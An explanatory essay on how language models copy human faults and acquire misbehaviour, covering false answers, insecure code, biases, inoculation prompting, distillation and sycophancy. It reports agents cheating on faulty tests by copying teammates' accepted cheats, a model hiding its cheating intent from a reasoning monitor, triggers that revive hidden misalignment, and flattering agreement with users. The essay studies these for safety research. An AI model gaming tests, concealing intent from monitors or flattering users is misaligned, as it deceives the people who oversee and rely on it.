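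A language model can give a false answer because it learned its training text poorly or because it accurately learned a false claim in that text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) illustrates the first case with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. Few writers would have made that mistake. The largest GPT-3 model also wrote that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a claim many people have written. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely in the training text. The model repeats a human error, much as a system trained on human driving can copy rolling stops.

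"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best performer, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. This is what we would expect if the models were copying human misconceptions, because larger models fit their training text better.

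Some of the smaller models' advantage in truthfulness could have come from saying little, since Lin and colleagues counted "no comment" as truthful and the smaller models gave less informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid answering. The researchers had also dropped draft questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which could have left them with questions it got wrong only because of their wording. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those versions.

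The 2021 scores no longer describe leading models. FutureAGI, a vendor of AI evaluation tools, reports that GPT-5.x, Claude Opus 4.7 and others score above 85% on a multiple-choice version as of May 2026. That version measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers, so the figure isn't comparable with 58%. The questions have also been public since 2021, so some models may have trained on them.

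Part of the improvement could come from later training that favors careful writers over careless ones. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues finetuned a small model called Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Finetuning on false answers cut that share to 10%. Finetuning on ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the rise.

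Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model had stored a truthful and an untruthful persona, and that finetuning selected one. They acknowledge that many of the questions contain a false premise, so "no" is often right, and the model may simply have learned to deny things. Their other test set, 83 common misconceptions from a different source, gives this simpler explanation some support. Truthful finetuning raised truthful answers there only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Finetuning on false answers lowered them to 31%, so untruthfulness carried over to new material more clearly than truthfulness did.

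### Insecure code

Public code contains programmers' shortcuts along with their skill. GitHub's Copilot, released in 2021, suggested code using a model trained on public code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious completion could create a security hole. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers chose risky situations on purpose, so the rate for everyday programming may have been lower.

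They also varied the text around the gap in one program that deletes an email address from a database. The program is open to SQL injection if it pastes a user's input into a database command, because an attacker can then add commands.

| Change to the program | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Secure database function added above the gap | 0 of 18 |
| Insecure database function added above the gap | 17 of 18 |
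| Comment asks for the task to be done securely | 10 of 25 |
| Words misspelled throughout | 13 of 23 |
| Names the author of a very popular code library | 4 of 25 |
| Names Hammond Pearce as the author | 11 of 24 |

The nearby function had by far the largest effect, as one would expect if the model infers what kind of programmer wrote the code it is continuing. Asking for security didn't help. The misspellings may have suggested a careless writer, although a single program is weak evidence. Neither author's name clearly changed the result from the original 6 in 25.

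These tests show that Copilot followed the code around it, but not that it reproduced the rate of insecure code in its training data, because Pearce and colleagues knew of no study that had measured that rate. Pearce and colleagues also point out that standards change. Programmers once considered MD5 secure for storing passwords, so a model can copy now-insecure code from someone who was following the best advice of the day.

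Newer models write safer code but still write some insecure code. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families on 119 tasks, with prompts that didn't mention security. In every family, the newest version produced working, secure code more often than the oldest. Still, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the newest versions' programs worked but failed a security test.

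Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found less progress. Across more than 100 models over four years, the average security pass rate has stayed at 56%, and the best recent model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Veracode sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in these results. Its average also covers a changing set of models, which can hide the kind of progress within model families that Santos de Moura and colleagues measured. The two studies report different trends, but both found that insecure code is still common.

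Some weaknesses appear in nearly every model. A program should remove line breaks from outside input before writing it to a log, because an attacker can use them to forge log entries. Models from all seven families almost always left the line breaks in. Companies that train their models separately are unlikely to end up with the same omission by chance. A plausible common source is a habit in the human code that they all train on.

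A difference between programming languages also fits this explanation. Programs that check a signed login token should require a particular signing algorithm. Among the models' working programs, 73% of those in Go and 71% of those in C got this check wrong, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library does not decode a token unless the programmer names the algorithm, so anyone who wrote working Python code with it had to name one, and the models nearly always did the same.

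Copying is a less obvious explanation for weaknesses that newer models have introduced. In one task, older models searched for the exact text, but the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the search term as a pattern with special symbols. This lets an attacker tie up the computer with a slow search. The newer models may have copied more sophisticated programmers, or later training may have rewarded more flexible code without checking its security.

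### Where cognitive biases come from

Language models also show some of the systematic errors in judgment that psychologists have found in people. In a test for anchoring, the model chooses what percentage of a budget to allocate. One version of the question first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The model shows anchoring if this irrelevant number raises its answer.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out which stage of training such biases come from. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the set of instructions and answers that developers had originally used to finetune each one. They finetuned each model on both sets, three times per set with different random seeds, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. A score of 1 means the full human bias, 0 means none, and −1 means the opposite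 bias.

If the finetuning data caused the biases, models finetuned on the same data should have similar scores. If pretraining caused them, models with the same pretraining should. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each model's average distance *a* to its own group with its average distance *b* to the other group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Grouping the models by pretraining gave an average of 0.104, while grouping them by finetuning data gave 0.028, little better than the 0.014 for random groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, that other people had finetuned. Pretraining therefore influenced these biases more than finetuning did.

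But 0.104 is low on a scale that runs to 1. Models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models with the same finetuning data. OLMo and T5 also differ in design as well as in the text they trained on, so the experiment can't show that human writing caused the biases.

Some results don't look like copies of human behavior. One test measures whether a believable conclusion affects a model's judgment of a valid argument. T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero before finetuning. After their original finetuning, T5 scored 0.50, while OLMo scored −0.32, the reverse of the human bias. When the researchers swapped the finetuning data, most of the models stayed biased in the same direction. Pretraining had evidently disposed the two models to respond differently to finetuning, but imitation of human reasoners doesn't explain why OLMo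 moved away from the human pattern.

### Recordings of people at work

Text and code are mostly finished work, but developers can also train a model on recordings of people working, such as someone using a computer. The observation is a screenshot with an instruction, and the action is a click or keystroke. This is closer to cloning a driver's behavior, since the model acts through the same controls as the demonstrator and its clicks change what appears next.

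A language model trained on recordings of people at work could copy their norm violations, just as a driving model could copy rolling stops. Suppose a company records employees approving expense claims, and they open the attached receipt only 30% of the time. A model that imitates them by always taking the most likely action would never open a receipt. Keeping only the recordings of completed tasks wouldn't remove the shortcut, because the employees approved every claim whether or not they opened the receipt.

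The screen doesn't show everything the employee knew, either. The employee may skip the attachment after checking the paper receipt on the desk, and the clone would copy the skipped step without the check. Pauses while the employee reads could also teach the clone to freeze, as idle stretches taught robots to do.

These are predictions based on the robot and driving results. Copilot's task, writing code, is closer to office work, and its suggestions reproduced shortcuts that programmers take. But Copilot learned from their finished code, not from the steps they took to write it.

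### Copying an example in the prompt

After training, a model can also imitate examples in its prompt. Given a few worked examples, it tends to continue the pattern, even a misleading one. *When Context Misleads* (2026) presents a benchmark of how often models stick to reality instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55% of the time, and the other leading models tested did so between 14% and 45% of the time. In one family of pretrained models, the larger ones were better at learning from examples in the prompt but also more likely to follow misleading ones.

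This tendency matters when AI agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Every agent was told to report a task it couldn't complete and not to write code aimed at the tests. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by making its program return the expected wrong answer for that input.

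Agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models responded to different degrees:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
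|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The record may have acted as permission, or it may have shown agents a method they hadn't thought of. Permission mattered, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when only the label was changed to add that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat. The method seems to matter too, because 68% is still a large majority. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway.

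Copying of this kind leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the mixture formula, the prompt changes the probability the model assigns to each kind of writer, while training can also change what each kind of writer does and how common each one is to begin with. The prompt's effect should therefore fade when the example is gone, and Vaid's results mostly fit this. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

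A language model can copy a cheat from a single example in its prompt, whereas a cloned driver's habits depend on thousands of recordings. Developers can also delete the example from the prompt. But if they later trained a model on the team's accepted work, the cheat would become a demonstration like any other. Vaid leaves open whether such training would cause lasting misconduct.

### Imitation or reward

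A language model might learn to cheat on tests from human text, which contains plenty of cheating. It might also learn through reinforcement learning, where finding a way to pass a faulty test earns a reward and makes the model more likely to do it again, even without a human example of that particular trick.

The two sources can also work together. Developers often reward a model while penalizing it for moving away from its starting behavior π₀. With β as the strength of that penalty and *r* as the reward, the best policy is

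$$\pi^*(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$$

Suppose a cheat earns a reward of 1, honest work that fails the faulty test earns 0, and β is 0.2. Training on that reward then multiplies the odds of cheating by about 148. Imitation affects how often the model cheats before this training. A model that starts out cheating 7% of the time ends up at 92%, while one that starts at 0.01% ends up at 1.5%.

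A fault copied from human text should already be present after pretraining, be common among human writers, and become more frequent as models fit their text better. The falsehoods in TruthfulQA fit this pattern fairly well. A fault learned from reward should instead grow during reinforcement learning and follow the weaknesses of whatever program or person gives the scores. Vaid cites a case in which researchers used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and made the monitor's output part of the training reward. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning.

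Experiments can separate the sources by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Earlier work had shown that finetuning a model on wrong answers in a narrow field can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. This could be imitation of the bad examples in the finetuning text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) removed such examples from later training and instead gave the model a higher score when its own answers were wrong, and the model still became broadly misaligned.

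So bad examples in later training aren't necessary. But the experiment doesn't rule out imitation in pretraining, and the paper suggests that the scores may have brought out something the model already contained. A score carries very little information about how to behave in unrelated situations, so the model must have got the rest from another source, and a persona learned from human text is a reasonable candidate.

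*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models pretrained on different selections of text about AI. The model trained on filtered text and the one given extra examples of well-behaved AI showed the least misconduct at first. After finetuning on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, all four became misaligned, and no selection protected consistently against this. Pretraining text therefore affects a model's initial behavior, but harmful later training can override that effect. Filtering text about AI also leaves in all the examples of ordinary human misconduct that a model could learn from.

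Vaid's agents are harder to classify, because they ran on finished models that had been through every stage of training. A single agent that saw no example of cheating, but read that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, cheated in 30 of 68 cases. This points away from copying, since one would expect a model rewarded for passing tests to act this way once it knew how its work would be graded. But people also work to the test when they know how it is marked, so a model could have learned this from text.

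The contrast with Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that later training matters, since all these models started from large amounts of human text. But Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the version or the setting. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one pretrained model on the same problems, rewarding one for passing faulty tests and the other only for correct programs. If both copies cheated equally often after seeing a teammate's cheat, the rewards would probably not be the cause.

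## Changing what language models absorb

Developers can counter copied faults in a language model by deleting bad text, labelling it or adding better text. These methods do little about drift or about a model treating its own output as information.

### Deleting bad text or labelling it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared deletion with labelling. They pretrained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens each. They targeted three faults: offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Their labelling method, conditional training, works as follows:

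1. Split each document into sentences, or each program into lines.
2. Use an automatic scorer to rate each piece for the fault.
3. Put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each piece, depending on whether its score passes a threshold.
4. Pretrain the model as usual to predict the text, including the markers.
5. When the model writes, start its text with the "good" marker.

After ordinary pretraining, the models' writing had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, on a scale from 0 to 1. Labelling cut this to 0.0011. Deleting the worst-scoring documents also worked well, and beat labelling on code style. But on code style and personal information, deletion moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method, which Korbak and colleagues took as a sign of lost ability. Labelled models roughly matched ordinary ones on language tests, but not at writing working programs, where deletion did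 better.

Labelling can beat deletion because it separates two kinds of writing that ordinary pretraining mixes:

$$\pi(a\mid x) = P(\text{good}\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,\text{good}) + P(\text{bad}\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,\text{bad})$$

Starting with the "good" marker makes the network produce the good kind of text. The network still learns grammar and facts from the bad text, which deletion would throw away. Deleting whole documents also removes good sentences. If 5% of sentences are offensive and scattered at random, 64% of 20-sentence documents contain at least one. Korbak and colleagues deleted documents by their average score, so their filter would have lost some good sentences and kept some bad ones.

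Labelling worked better the earlier it started. On personal information, where lower is better, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with labels in only the second half, and 0.0023 with labels in only the last tenth. But none of the methods made the models safe against hostile users. When another model searched for prompts that triggered the fault, the scores kept getting worse over ten rounds.

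These results probably overstate slightly how well labelling works, because the same scorers labelled the training text and graded the models' writing. The method also needs a scorer that can detect the fault, which is easy for an email address but hard for a popular falsehood.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing habits. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats left models without knowledge of the subject, even after someone later tampered with them. It also cites two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes left models less robust to certain attacks after safety training. A plausible reason is that a model can't easily reconstruct a technical fact missing from its training data but can assemble an insult from ordinary words. Examples of insults may also help it learn what to avoid.

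### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also add good examples. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with its four 6.9-billion-parameter models. For one model, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. They then asked each model, as an AI assistant, to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

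| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers wrote about 2,800 documents for each covered scenario, so the model could have learned the answers to those. The drop from 40% to 6% on scenarios the documents didn't cover suggests that it learned something more general. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it, which a model can't learn when documents are only deleted.

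The difference persisted after standard later training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2% bad actions compared with 13.2%, both without that instruction). The good examples lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

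Unexpectedly, after later training, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI chose bad actions less often than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that the extra bad examples may have made the behavior easier to target in later training, which would fit the argument for labelling such examples instead of deleting them. But they trained each model only once, and their test, a choice between two written options, is a poor guide to what a model does in a long task.

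### Requesting the fault during training

When developers have only flawed examples for finetuning, they can still reduce how much of the flaw the model carries over. During finetuning, they add an instruction that asks for the flaw, and they leave that instruction out when people use the model. In 2025, two groups discovered that they were both testing this idea, and they gave it the same name, inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) each published a paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

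Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered ordinary questions in English, often still in capitals. They think the instruction works by making the Spanish less surprising, which leaves training less to change. For a choice between two languages, let *z* be the log-odds that the model writes Spanish and *p* the probability. Then

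$$\frac{d\log p}{dz} = 1 - p$$

If the model would write Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it, the instruction cuts the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The model still gives the capitals a low probability, so it still learns to write them.

The instruction has to describe the fault that the model should not learn. Tan and colleagues finetuned models on insecure code while telling them that they were malicious and evil. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior beyond coding that such finetuning otherwise causes. But the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed.

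Wichers and colleagues finetuned a model on programs that cheated by returning the answer one visible test expected. They paired these programs with instructions asking for code that would pass only that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems than before finetuning, even though every training example was a cheat. It had presumably learned how to lay out a program without learning to cheat when it wasn't asked to.

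Small changes in an instruction's wording can ruin its effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better at stopping a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the fault before finetuning. In four of five cases, how strongly an instruction produced the fault correlated with how well it worked, at between 0.57 and 0.90. This method failed in the fifth case because the original model didn't follow instructions. The protection also seemed to weaken with longer training, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave on request.

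More seriously, the fault may remain hidden. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked for its name in the format of those answers, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Seven of these said "Hitler" at most 1% of the time without the instruction but close to 100% of the time with it. Some models gave the name even when the instruction was changed to "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

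Diluting bad examples also hid the misalignment. GPT-4o finetuned on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues asked it to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% were misaligned. A developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have thought the model was safe.

The inoculating instruction acts as a label, and other prompts that resemble it closely enough can also bring back the fault. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revive more of the fault when they bring the model's internal activity closer to its state under the instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) made the label an invented token that ordinary users would never type. Every test prompt containing the token increased misbehavior,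 and English synonyms for it often did too.

### When a model takes its own output as evidence

Inoculation can also reduce a model's reliance on a spurious cue that developers can name. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. When they reversed this pattern in testing, accuracy fell. Stating the pattern in the training instruction recovered most of the loss, while instructions about food or shoe size did much worse.

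*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a confusion about causes that can remain even when the model predicts its demonstrator perfectly. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The imitator sees only which box the demonstrator opens and what is inside.

Write θ for the box that holds the prize and *a* for the box someone opens. Before anyone acts, each box has a probability of one half. If the demonstrator opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

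$$P(\theta{=}1\mid a{=}1) = \frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12 + 0\times\tfrac12} = 1$$

This is correct, because the demonstrator's choice reveals where the prize is. When the imitator acts alone, it copies the demonstrator's overall behavior, so it picks a box at random. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, and it is wrong half the time.

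The error comes from the 1 and the 0, which describe someone who knows where the prize is. The imitator would pick box 1 with a probability of one half in either case. Treating its choice as an intervention means using that probability instead:

$$P(\theta{=}1\mid \mathrm{do}(a{=}1)) = \frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\times\tfrac12} = \frac12$$

The imitator's own choice cancels out, and it learns about the boxes only from what it finds inside.

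Repeated choices can make the mistake worse. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, its probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, because a skilled player's choice would outweigh one loss. After five straight losses on machine 3, the probability reaches 89%. If the imitator instead treats its choice as an intervention, the first loss lowers the probability to 8%.

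Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 plays. Two of the three runs that counted choices as evidence settled on a bad machine. All three runs with interventions mostly played the best machine by the end. Three runs per version only illustrate the effect, but the calculation doesn't depend on them.

A language model can make the same mistake with its own words. If it invents a blood pressure reading in a doctor's note, it may then recommend treatment as if someone had taken that reading. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that names Maxwell as the author of a text and then receives that claim as part of its next input. The problem is small when the prompt already contains what the writer would have known.

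Ortega and colleagues train a model to treat its actions as interventions by letting it act, then asking a demonstrator who knows the hidden facts what the right action would have been. The model's own action stays in its history. In the box example, the model learns that its earlier picks don't predict the demonstrator's answer. Recordings alone can't provide this training because they don't show what would have happened if the model had picked the other box.

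DAgger also labels situations the learner has reached, but for a different reason. Its advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner predicts the demonstrator better, whereas this error remains even when prediction is perfect.

### Training on the model's own output

Developers use a close relative of DAgger against drift in language models. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model gives its own probabilities for each next token along the way. With D as a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, the student minimizes

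$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\text{student}}}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t}),\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Ordinary distillation is closer to behavior cloning because the teacher writes the text *x*. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide to the method of that name by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that the student then learns in contexts the teacher tends to reach rather than those it tends to reach itself. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the argument about quadratic versus linear error growth to language-model agents.

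A teacher model can label far more text than a person could. It also gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole attempt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, a family of language models, got better results with a teacher model than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the computing time. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model with more than ten specialized teachers.

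On-policy distillation can fail even with a stronger teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the student's training has not already covered.

The method has a particular weakness with agents that take many steps. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that a student's mistakes can lead to situations unfamiliar to the teacher too, so the teacher's advice gets worse where the student most needs it. DAgger's assumption that the demonstrator knows what to do wherever the learner ends up can therefore fail. They let the teacher take some turns early in training and gradually reduce its share to zero, much as the demonstrator can share control in DAgger's early rounds.

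According to *ATOD* (2026), close agreement between student and teacher late in a task doesn't necessarily mean the student has learned. The paper's method weights each turn by 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*), where *d* measures their disagreement and *h* measures uncertainty, both scaled from 0 to 1. A turn with little disagreement (0.1) but high uncertainty (0.8) still gets a weight of 0.82.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how agents that fix software bugs drift from the expert they were trained to imitate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the agents' histories and the expert's grew sharply between about turns 10 and 30, then more slowly.

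In their remedy, the student starts a task and the expert takes over after a random number of turns, up to 30. In one example, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's turns. The table shows how many of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified a student with 32 billion parameters then solved.

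| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| With corrections, but also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| With corrections, but keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The gain from corrections over expert runs alone was 20 problems, so chance could account for part of it. The last two rows are more striking. Training on the student's own turns removed almost all the benefit, even though every run had ended in success. Repetitive runs, in which an agent took the same action three times in a row or kept reading files, made up under 4% of the data. They had also passed the tests, which checked only the final result.

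Lauffer and colleagues did not tell the expert that another model had taken the earlier turns. If the student wrongly stated which file contained the bug, the expert could have treated that claim as its own conclusion. Corrections from a stronger model therefore don't automatically fix the mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe. To fix it, the teacher needs information the student lacks, such as the location of the bug. On-policy distillation also passes on the teacher's habits. If the teacher tends to leave line breaks in log entries, it will give that insecure code a high probability in the student's programs too.

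### Raters who reward agreement

People who correct a model bring their own habits, as drivers do when they label a rolled stop as correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers fit a reward to those choices and train the model to increase it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing comparisons and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with users sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

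Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. The usual model of such comparisons gives the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where *r* is the reward. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 60% of the time. The fitted reward for agreeing is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With the earlier penalty of β = 0.2 for moving away from the starting model, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5⁵, or 7.6. A model that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time.

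*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarizes a more general condition from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Whether agreement increases or decreases depends on its covariance with the learned reward across the starting model's answers. It tends to increase if agreeing answers get a higher reward on average than other answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also notes that earlier evidence for this explanation is mostly observational and doesn't clearly separate the possible causes.

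Adding raters would not remove a bias they share, and a majority vote would strengthen it, as in the jury theorem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same biases, and that checking their agreement with one another won't reveal these shared biases.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes changing the training so that it can't make the model agree with users more often, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. This prevents raters from making the model more sycophantic, but a model that agreed too often before this training could continue to do so.
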